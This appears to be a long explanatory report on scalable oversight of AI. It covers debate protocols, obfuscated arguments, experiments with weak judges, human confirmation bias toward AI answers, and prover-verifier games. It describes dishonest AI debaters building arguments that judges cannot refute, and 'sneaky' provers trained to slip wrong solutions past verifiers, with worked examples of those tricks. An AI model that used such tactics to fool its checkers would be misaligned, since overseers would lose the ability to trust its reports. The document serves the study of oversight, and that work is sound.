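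Suppose Alice says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. She claims that three of them are no greater than 5 and that two are "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the second claim, she can say she meant to include 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he instead objects that she has counted 5 twice, she can say she meant to exclude it. Alice can answer whichever objection the judge is considering, but no single meaning of "between" would let her answer both.

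In cross-examination, Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the moment she made the claim. The copy doesn't know which objection Bob will raise. If the copy includes 5, Bob objects that Alice counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, he objects that only 7 is left. If different copies give different answers, he shows the judge the contradiction. Guan and colleagues use the same idea when they rewind a single prover between questions.

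Ambiguity is harder to spot in physics. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the displacement of the ice and air together increased, but it doesn't. The honest debater found this hard to explain in the 250 characters allowed, but could have settled it by asking a saved copy of the dishonest debater which meaning was intended.

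A 2018 experiment suggests that making a liar commit to a specific claim in advance can help. Irving and colleagues had two players, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, reveal a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The honest player won 89% of the games when the liar had to name its digit beforehand, but only 74% when the liar could win with any wrong digit.

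In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be too long to write down. Alice has to commit to every detail of such a solution because Bob can ask her copies about any of them. The theory again assumes unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also suspect the game has no stable way to play, because a dishonest debater does best when its answers match those of its own copies but surprise its opponent, which may be another copy of the same model.

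### What honesty costs

If the AIs have limited computing power, a liar might quickly invent a claim that would take centuries to refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest AI does little more work than it takes to solve the problem. It can still win against a liar with unlimited computing power. The simplest version has three steps:

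1. Alice writes out all her work, including her prediction of what a person would say wherever the work calls for human judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

For a long legal contract, Alice would predict an expert's opinion of every passage, Bob would name one passage, and the expert would read only that one. The expert's work therefore wouldn't grow with the contract's length. With a single prover, random checks would protect the overseer only if the contract could tolerate some wrong answers, but here Bob can win by finding one bad clause.

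People don't always agree, so in a second version Alice predicts probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. When the work needs a random outcome, the two AIs generate it together, so Alice can't pick a series of outcomes that are each plausible but very unlikely together.

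Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long piece of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if no human probability changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human answers the judge needs then grows with K² but not with the length of the work. That number can still be very large, since even with K = 1 the paper's formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. People writing proofs of this kind rarely try to keep such figures low, so a real system might need far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

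A more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that people can judge. Suppose she solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and people would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one. The full argument then has a million steps. Alice would write far less if she wrote out only her own 1,000 steps, let Bob pick one, and expanded just that one, for a total of 2,000. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this shortcut fails because Bob may know that one of the 1,000 steps is wrong without knowing which.

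### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), call a long argument obfuscated if both sides know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can find the error. They reported that dishonest debaters could often produce such arguments.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and the example assumes that neither AI can find them. The smaller factor must lie below the number's square root. Alice, who is lying, says that the number is prime. In a slightly tidied version of the example, she picks a number X and makes two claims:

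- There is no prime factor below X.
- There is no prime factor from X up to the square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. Bob knows from the test that one of them is false, but not which one. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range. So he has to guess, and guess again each time Alice splits the range he picked. After one wrong guess, Alice is defending a true claim and will win. If his chances are even each time, he will guess right ten times in a row in about one in a thousand debates, and this argument takes about a thousand splits.

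In the debate about primes up to 16, Bob could win because he could count the primes in every range. Here he knows only that there is an error somewhere, and the judge can't just take his word for it. Bob argues that a lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right when it finds that a number isn't prime. Alice can reply that one of these two claims must be wrong, although she can't tell which.

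In both cases, the judge sees one AI defending a long argument and another insisting that it has an error somewhere. Any step the judge picks from Bob's argument will be correct, and a step from Alice's almost certainly will be too. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would have to check enough steps to find a rare error. An overseer who can check that many steps doesn't need a debate, because she can have both AIs write out their full arguments and check them herself.

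Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that an error in a proof about the test would be much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so Alice's failure to find an error counts against her. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, it was possible to construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying, and they couldn't distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

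Honest arguments in physics were also long, and a mistake in any one of their many steps could undermine them. One argument already had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. At the ends of its branches, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, 100% against 96%. Small doubts compound, so if 30 independent steps must all be true and each has a 96% chance, the conclusion has only a 29% chance. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano think that is probably unreasonable to expect.

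The problem greatly limits what debate can guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the AIs have realistic computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that an AI could support with a written proof of manageable length. They would also trust a longer argument if it could be wrong only by containing many errors, because a few random checks would then find one. Much expert knowledge meets neither condition. A physicist may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer because of concepts and intuitions built up over years, yet be unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

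*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a possible remedy, in which Bob tests whether Alice could know what she claims. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. He knows the answer, so he can show the judge whether the copy is bluffing. But the test works only if the copy cannot tell his puzzle from a real one, and for some problems, creating a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one.

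### Prover-estimator debate

A newer protocol no longer requires Bob to find the error. In the version by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice is the prover, who argues for an answer. Bob is the estimator, who only says how likely her claims are to be true. If Alice thinks his estimates are wrong, she has to say where and in which direction. The debate goes as follows:

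1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice gets a starting reward, which is higher on average the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. If his new estimates imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice said, she gains. If they imply the opposite, she loses.
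4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for it.
5. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict decides Alice's final bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. When she says in the last round that his estimate *p* is too low, she gains 1 − *p* if the claim is true and loses *p* if it is false.

Suppose Alice says that a program with ten functions has no bugs. Both AIs know that one function has a bug, but not which one. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to name a function, and he would lose nine times out of ten. Here he can say that each function has a 90% chance of being correct. Alice picks one and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the function is correct and she gains 0.1, but one time in ten it has the bug and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing.

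In general, Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are true, as long as Alice can't tell in which direction his estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, estimates that meet this condition exist and take only moderately more computing power than her strategy does, provided she makes few subclaims at a time.

They also prove limits on Alice's average reward. Let *d* be the number of times she splits a claim, and let ρ (explained below) measure how sensitive her argument is to errors. If she is honest and knows whether each of her subclaims is true, she can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. If only a share P of her answers are right, Bob can hold her average reward to P/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a small amount that he can reduce with more computing power. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly, and developers can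 use her average reward to check whether training has worked.

### Why stability matters

An honest Alice is guaranteed her minimum only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability *e* of being answered wrongly, the probability that these errors change the conclusion is at most ρ × *e*. This must hold even if the errors occur in the worst possible combination.

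| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Ten subclaims, all of which must be true | 10 |
| A drug works according to most studies, and two thirds of them say so | 4 |
| Three true subclaims, any two of which are enough | 1.5 |

Suppose the program has no bugs. Bob says falsely that exactly one of the ten functions has a bug, with a 10% chance for each. This is consistent with his false claim that the program is faulty, so Alice can't catch him until a person inspects a function. Even then she gains only 0.1, because he was wrong by 10 percentage points about that function.

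To compensate, the protocol makes the bets in each round ρ times larger than in the one before. With ρ set to 10, an honest Bob would pay Alice 0.01 in this debate, and lying would cost him ten times as much. But with ρ set to 2, an honest Bob would pay her 0.25, so he loses less by lying. Alice then earns too little for being right, and training may teach her not to use the argument.

If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol may therefore reject that answer. The limit on her reward for lying doesn't depend on stability, so unstable arguments don't help her get a false answer accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety. Chen and colleagues require a similar property, robustness, with a single prover, but their protocol needs it to avoid accepting false answers.

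Setting ρ higher allows more arguments but makes training slower. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^*d*. With ten splits into three subclaims each, that number is about 58 if any two subclaims are enough, but about 59,000 if all three must be true.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee that Bob needs only moderately more computing power holds when there are few subclaims. He must give a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and the bound on his work grows with the cube of the number of combinations. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and the cube of that is over a billion. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its method for constructing him requires access to the right answers, so training would have to find him another way.

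The guarantee applies to averages over many questions and doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any particular one. This may be enough to train an AI to be generally truthful, but it is less reassuring to an overseer who has to make a single decision about whether a system is safe to release.

The debate may also reach questions on which people are systematically wrong. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer towards such questions. The Alignment Project, an international fund for AI safety research, lists whether the estimator can keep the debate away from them as an open question. The fund also points out that the protocol dropped the counterarguments of the original debates, and it wants them restored.

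The first version of the protocol, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem caused by the definition of stability. Three of the current authors found the error and corrected it in the 2026 version.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work in 2025, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, since an overseer can already avoid accepting false claims by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post. A defender of the protocol replied that the result should matter to most people who knew about the problem, because they hadn't realised that it could only keep an overseer from accepting true claims.

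Both sides seem to agree that the protocol improves on ignoring all suspicious arguments, because it can accept stable ones and gives the AI a reason to look for them. How much it helps depends on how many important claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Several independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but The Alignment Project warns that an AI may offer evidence that only looks independent. For example, ten audits of a hospital's weight records are worth little more than one if they all rely on the same printed "kg".

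Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that important claims might fall into two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step of their proofs, but a computer could check those proofs. Scientific claims usually rest on many pieces of evidence, so debaters could make stable arguments about them. The claim "No child gets a toxic dose" fits neither group well. It depends on every weight that staff enter, as a mathematical claim depends on every step of its proof, but a computer can't prove that a nurse will never enter a weight in pounds.

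## Do weak judges decide better when they hear both sides?

The guarantees for debate assume that the AIs argue as well as possible and that the judge gets the last small step right. Real judges may do worse, and experiments can measure how much worse. Philosophers had already asked whether a layperson who listens to two disagreeing experts can work out which one to believe.

### Choosing between rival experts

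Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is the best-known treatment of how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Suppose two doctors disagree about a drug. The patient can't assess a claim about how the drug binds to a receptor, but she can notice that one doctor answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. Goldman calls the first doctor's advantage "dialectical superiority". He argues that a layperson can reasonably treat it as a sign of greater knowledge, even if she can't follow the reasons.

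Goldman concedes that the better arguer may not know more. A skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed just by answering quickly and smoothly. He therefore lists other evidence a layperson can use: what other experts think, and the experts' credentials, interests, biases, and track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these, because a layperson can sometimes check them. For example, someone who can't follow the calculations behind a predicted eclipse can still see whether it happens.

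The reply is especially worrying for debate between AIs, because training rewards them for winning. Goldman's argument also applies only partly, because it is about identifying which expert knows more, and two copies of the same AI have the same knowledge. The judge has to hope instead that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

### Experiments with hidden texts, 2022 to 2024

The early experiments used hard questions about stories several thousand words long. In two studies from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for a right and a wrong answer in front of judges who hadn't read the whole story. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* reported that the arguments didn't help the judges, and adding counterarguments in the second study didn't help either. Judges did do better when they were shown well-chosen extracts from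 the story.

In later experiments, the judges couldn't see the story, but the debaters could quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) compared human debates with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and weaker models 76% of the time, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. A program marked the quotations that appeared in the story, so judges didn't have to trust the debaters to quote accurately. The results also bear on Goldman's worry about skill, because accuracy rose when both sides of a debate became more persuasive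 but fell with more capable consultants, whom judges agreed with more often whether they were right or wrong.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weak models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy, but on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters could, it did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

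A judge who hasn't seen the story can do little better than guess at first, and one true quotation may settle the question. So much of the gain in these experiments probably came from debaters passing on evidence. That would help an overseer who has no time to read hundreds of pages of company records, but we can learn less from these results about an overseer who has all the evidence and can't evaluate it.

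Consultancy was also a weak baseline for debate. The experimenters usually told the consultant which answer to defend, and half the time it was the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. In "open consultancy", the AI defends the answer it prefers, as an AI normally would. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kenton's team found no consistent overall advantage for debate over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right.

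### When the judge can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on problems where nothing was hidden from the judge. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debates, another copy of the same model, the critic, wrote whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

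Some of the model pairs worked on 976 programming contest problems. The others worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A solution counted as correct if it passed the hidden tests for a programming problem or exactly matched the target grid for a puzzle.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If three quarters of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 75% but a macro-F1 of only 43%, because it never recognises an incorrect solution.

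| Debater / judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking: consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% / 100% |
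| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% / 53% |

In the three pairs that improved with debate, the main change was that judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. Under consultancy, judges accepted a wrong solution in 16% to 28% of all verdicts, and debate lowered that share by 7 to 10 percentage points in each pair. Debate hardly changed how often judges rejected correct solutions. By the study's counts, Gemini 3 Flash still accepted 22% of the wrong solutions it saw after a debate, Qwen3.5-35B 33%, and Opus 4.5 47%.

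The 14-point Qwen gain probably overstates how much debate helps. The instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to test the solution itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these warnings, the judge did better in consultancy and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points. The warnings seem to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. In one debate, both sides correctly said that a program worked, but the judge overruled them because of a bug that the previous line of code made impossible.

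Using the larger Qwen model as the judge reduced the gain further, to 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 points with the simpler ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The debate scores barely changed, but the stronger judge needed less help to evaluate a solution. This supports the idea that debate helps most when the judge is much weaker than the debaters.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

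Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic must tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge does when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of repeating or dismissing it.

The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two of the pairs still gained nothing. In those two, the critic was no better at classifying solutions than the judge was alone, and the judge did less checking of its own when there was a critic. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 82% to 31%.

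The problem "Construct a tree" shows how a good objection can help. Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, a program has to build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program reported that no tree exists when *s* was below *n* or above a certain maximum. But the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from a star, where one central point is joined to all the others. The centre's subtree has *n* points, and each of the other *n* − 1 subtrees has one.

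Without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs and a trivial case with two points, marked every check as passed and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic brought up the star-shaped tree. The judge then worked out the bound for itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible total in that case is 5, so the program should have reported that no such tree existed, but it built one. The judge correctly rejected the program, which failed six of its ten hidden tests.

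In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for *n* = 0, but wrongly said that it printed 0. The program printed 4 and should have printed 1. The judge drew up a table in which the program had a special rule for *n* = 0 and printed 1. The program was only a few lines long and had no such rule, but the judge accepted it with 99% confidence.

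In both cases the critic made a correct objection that the judge could have tested with a short calculation. Only the Qwen judge did the calculation. An overseer who looked only at structure would have seen an objection, a reply and a table of checks in both debates. The gain came from checking content, and the critic helped by making that check small enough for the judge to do.

The judge can't believe every objection, because some are false. In the programming debates, critics objected to a correct solution in 3% to 11% of cases. One critic skipped a line while tracing a correct program, reached the wrong output, and repeated the trace even after the proposer pointed out the missing line. Critics wrongly objected less often on the ARC puzzles, in fewer than 2% of cases. A false rule is easy to test there against the example grids.

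Five pairs of models are too few to confirm the explanation. Both conditions held in all three pairs that gained and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Claude Opus produced the figures on checking by reading samples of the transcripts, and no human had tested its ratings for reliability. The fall from 82% to 31% is probably too large to be a rating error, but smaller differences in the table may not be meaningful.

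The experiment also didn't include a deceptive critic. The instructions for the programming tasks described a collaborative review that both sides could win, so the critic did best by being accurate. In the pairs that gained from debate, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's own. An overseer who knew that the critic was honest could therefore have used its verdict directly. Overseers need a judge because they don't know whether the critic is honest.

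The exchange between the two sides also didn't matter much. When Elasky and colleagues removed everything after the critic's first message, 94% to 99% of the verdicts in the three successful pairs stayed the same. Hearing a second proposer defend its own solution didn't reproduce the gain in either Qwen pair. Judges benefited from one independent objection, and the repeated narrowing of the dispute that the theory of debate relies on played almost no role. Longer exchanges might still matter in training or on problems too large for one objection to settle.

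### When the answer key is wrong

An experiment on debate can mislead if the experimenters' own answers are wrong. Earlier work by Elasky and Nakasako used another set of programming tasks, BigCodeBench, in which some correct solutions were marked wrong. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test required nine. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Debate seemed to do great harm in this experiment, because judges who saw a debate accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution.

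Mathematics caused a different difficulty. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. A critic could therefore correctly refute a step without showing that the final answer was wrong. The team now wants to grade individual steps instead of final answers.

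### People who already trust the AI

People who oversee a capable AI usually know that it is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues tested how knowing this affects the way people check its answers. Each of 106 people answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's list of points to look up when checking its answer.

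GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The people with the list were right on 73% and those without it on 74%, so neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when they were wrong. This also happened among participants who received a $15 bonus for nearly every right answer.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the final version of the study, quotes a participant who had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". But the lists were a weak guide to errors. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggested points would help a non-expert find the right answer.

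Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two others scored 50% and 58%, so results from ten people are weak evidence about whether people should do their own research first.

An earlier experiment in the same project came closer to debate. In it, 192 people answered four questions each and could talk to GPT-3.5, which was right on three of the four. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But when the model's own answer was wrong, the people who had read both sides did clearly better. Recchia and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but Kenton's judges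 and most of Elasky's also benefited mainly when the AI was wrong.

Two results that are more optimistic may partly reflect what the judges already knew. In one, a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a model answered factual questions better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts, they found that longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

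The other result comes from *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Overseers 400 Elo points weaker than the AI, a gap that in chess gives the stronger player odds of ten to one, succeeded in 52% of debates and in no more than 14% of the other games. More capable judges did better at debate, but the questions didn't get harder, so the better judges may have known more of the answers themselves.

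According to the 2026 version of the confirmation-bias study, there was still no known published test in which an oversight protocol beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Elasky's results don't fill this gap, because the judges were models. The AI systems in the human experiments are also several generations old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so people would have even more reason to stop looking for them.

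### Accepting an answer until someone refutes it

If a judge only has to check specific objections, an overseer could accept any answer to which nobody can find a valid objection. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare AI systems on mathematics without an answer key. An answer counts as correct unless a critic identifies an error, or a gap that makes the answer uncheckable, and the adjudicators agree. The adjudicators only have to judge the critic's claim, not the whole answer.

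Eight models each wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics and tried to answer the other models' questions. To exclude impossible questions, each model also had to answer its own questions, and those answers had to survive criticism from all the other models. A panel of models ruled on the objections. People with advanced degrees spent about 90 hours settling the cases on which the panel disagreed.

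The resulting ranking of the eight models agreed fairly well with their results in established mathematics competitions, with a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.85. It hardly changed when a single model replaced the human adjudicators, even when that model was GPT-3.5, by far the weakest at answering the questions. A weak judge can apparently decide whether an objection is right without being able to solve the problem. But the ranking doesn't test the judge strictly, because it averages over many rulings and can stay the same when some are wrong.

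Marro and colleagues say that an answer's survival doesn't show it is correct. They compared 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same questions and found contradictions in 160 (4%). The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and below 0.5% for pairs of leading models. The low rate among leading models is encouraging, but the comparison can't detect errors they share.

The judge then depends on the critics to find the flaws. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that call a solution flawed can also say what is wrong with it. The best model identified the flaw in 80% of flawed solutions to medical exam questions, while a single clinician identified it in 34%. Some AI critics therefore already find errors that an expert would miss.

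The models did much worse with arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the fault in 40% of these, compared with 26% for human programmers. The experts often disagreed about what the fault was, so some cases may have had no clear answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Still, if a critic correctly says that something is wrong but gives a bad reason, the judge has nothing useful to check.

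### Use in production

The labs already use AI to review AI, though there is no record of debate being used in production. Bodkin and colleagues cite the creator of Claude Code, who says Anthropic has reached a stage of development where reviews are automatic and people step in only for exceptions. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who sees no choice but to have one copy of a model read another's output. Both practices resemble the critic's role in a debate, but neither account includes a separate judge who checks the objections.

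In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that wrote criticisms of code for human reviewers. Reviewers who used it outperformed those who didn't 60% of the time, and the company said it was starting to build similar models into the process people use to rate its AI's answers.

Elasky and colleagues recommend two tests before anyone relies on such a system. The overseer should measure whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does alone, and should read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the objections. The first test requires questions with known answers from the same field. These are easy to find for programming contests, but for a long research plan it may take years to learn whether the critic was right.

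## Can an AI be trained to write arguments that a weaker checker can check?

A critic helps a judge by pointing to something small enough to check. The AI that writes the argument could also make it easy to check if its developers rewarded it for legibility, which is how easily a weaker checker can tell whether reasoning is correct. But an AI rewarded for passing a check may also learn to write false arguments that pass.

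### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed training a writer, called the prover, and a checker, called the verifier, against each other on yes-or-no questions. The verifier is a weak neural network that is rewarded for giving the right answer. The prover is a stronger network that sends the verifier a message and is rewarded when the verifier says "yes", whether or not that is correct. Their rewards conflict only when the right answer is "no".

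The verifier should learn a valid proof system, meaning rules that an honest prover can satisfy and a lying one can't. Anil and colleagues asked whether the game's equilibria, where neither player has a reason to change its strategy, produce such a system. They found that the answer depends on which player commits to a strategy first and on when the players see the question.

| Order of events | Is an equilibrium a valid proof system? | What can go wrong |
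|---|---|---|
| Verifier commits before the prover and before the question appears | Always | Nothing |
| Both commit at once, then the question appears | Not always | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then the verifier, then the question appears | Not reliably | The prover's messages carry no information |
| The question appears before the verifier commits | Not reliably | The verifier states the answer without checking anything |

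When the verifier commits to its rules first, the prover will exploit any weakness in them, so the verifier does best to choose rules without any. The proof assumes that such rules exist and that the verifier can learn them.

A prover that commits first does best by sending uninformative messages. Its penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the correct answer to half the questions is "yes". If the messages carry no information, the verifier gives "yes" 50% every time and the prover's penalty is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier give "yes" 99% when it is correct and 1% when it isn't, the average penalty rises to 2.31, because the penalty for a confident "no" is so large. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of releasing so much material that people can't tell what is true.

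Anil and colleagues tried the game on small pictures, each containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier had to tell the colour of the plus but could look at only part of the picture, which the prover chose. When the plus was not the colour the prover claimed, the prover learned to send the verifier to the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject the claim anyway. The researchers then froze the verifier and went on training the prover to fool it. The verifier still rejected all the false claims, and it rejected 99% of them when the researchers optimised the messages directly. A verifier trained with a cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims.

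The message in this game only identifies a patch, and the verifier still has to check the patch's content. Through training, the prover learned to keep that check small, and the verifier learned not to skip it.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran the first large test of the idea with language models. They used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round of training had two phases:

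1. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover played one of two roles, chosen at random. In the helpful role, it earned most for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the sneaky role, it earned most for wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

Solutions that fooled the verifier in one round became training material for it in the next, so the sneaky prover had to keep finding new tricks, which took more training steps as the rounds went on. The tricks also became subtler, as two examples from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) show. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that Shawna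 is 9 and that five times 9 is 36. In round 3, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is correct, and the only mistake is making Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, so a checker has to go back to the question to find it.

To test whether solutions that suited the small verifier also suited people, Kirchner and colleagues had 75 raters judge solutions within 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four raters who did no better than chance. They present the raters' accuracy in graphs and describe the trends in words:

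- When training rewarded only correct final answers, the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and became largely unintelligible. By OpenAI's account, raters made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.
- Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, they did as well as on the original model's solutions, though the prover now solved many more problems.
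- Raters judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately as the rounds went on.

The last result comes from a pilot with ten raters, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have improved with practice or grown tired, so this result is weaker evidence than the other two.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. OpenAI says the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model, which would place the original model near 40%. Current models can solve such problems easily, so the tax could be very different for them, and it matters more on tasks that are still hard.

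The verifier's size relative to the prover also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was too weak, and training became unstable and produced gibberish. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems. But if the gap in ability must lie within a certain range, developers would have to keep finding suitable verifiers as their provers improve.

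### Where the answer key comes from

Both phases of this training need an answer key. The verifier learned from solutions marked correct or wrong according to their final answers, and the prover's reward depended on the same marks.

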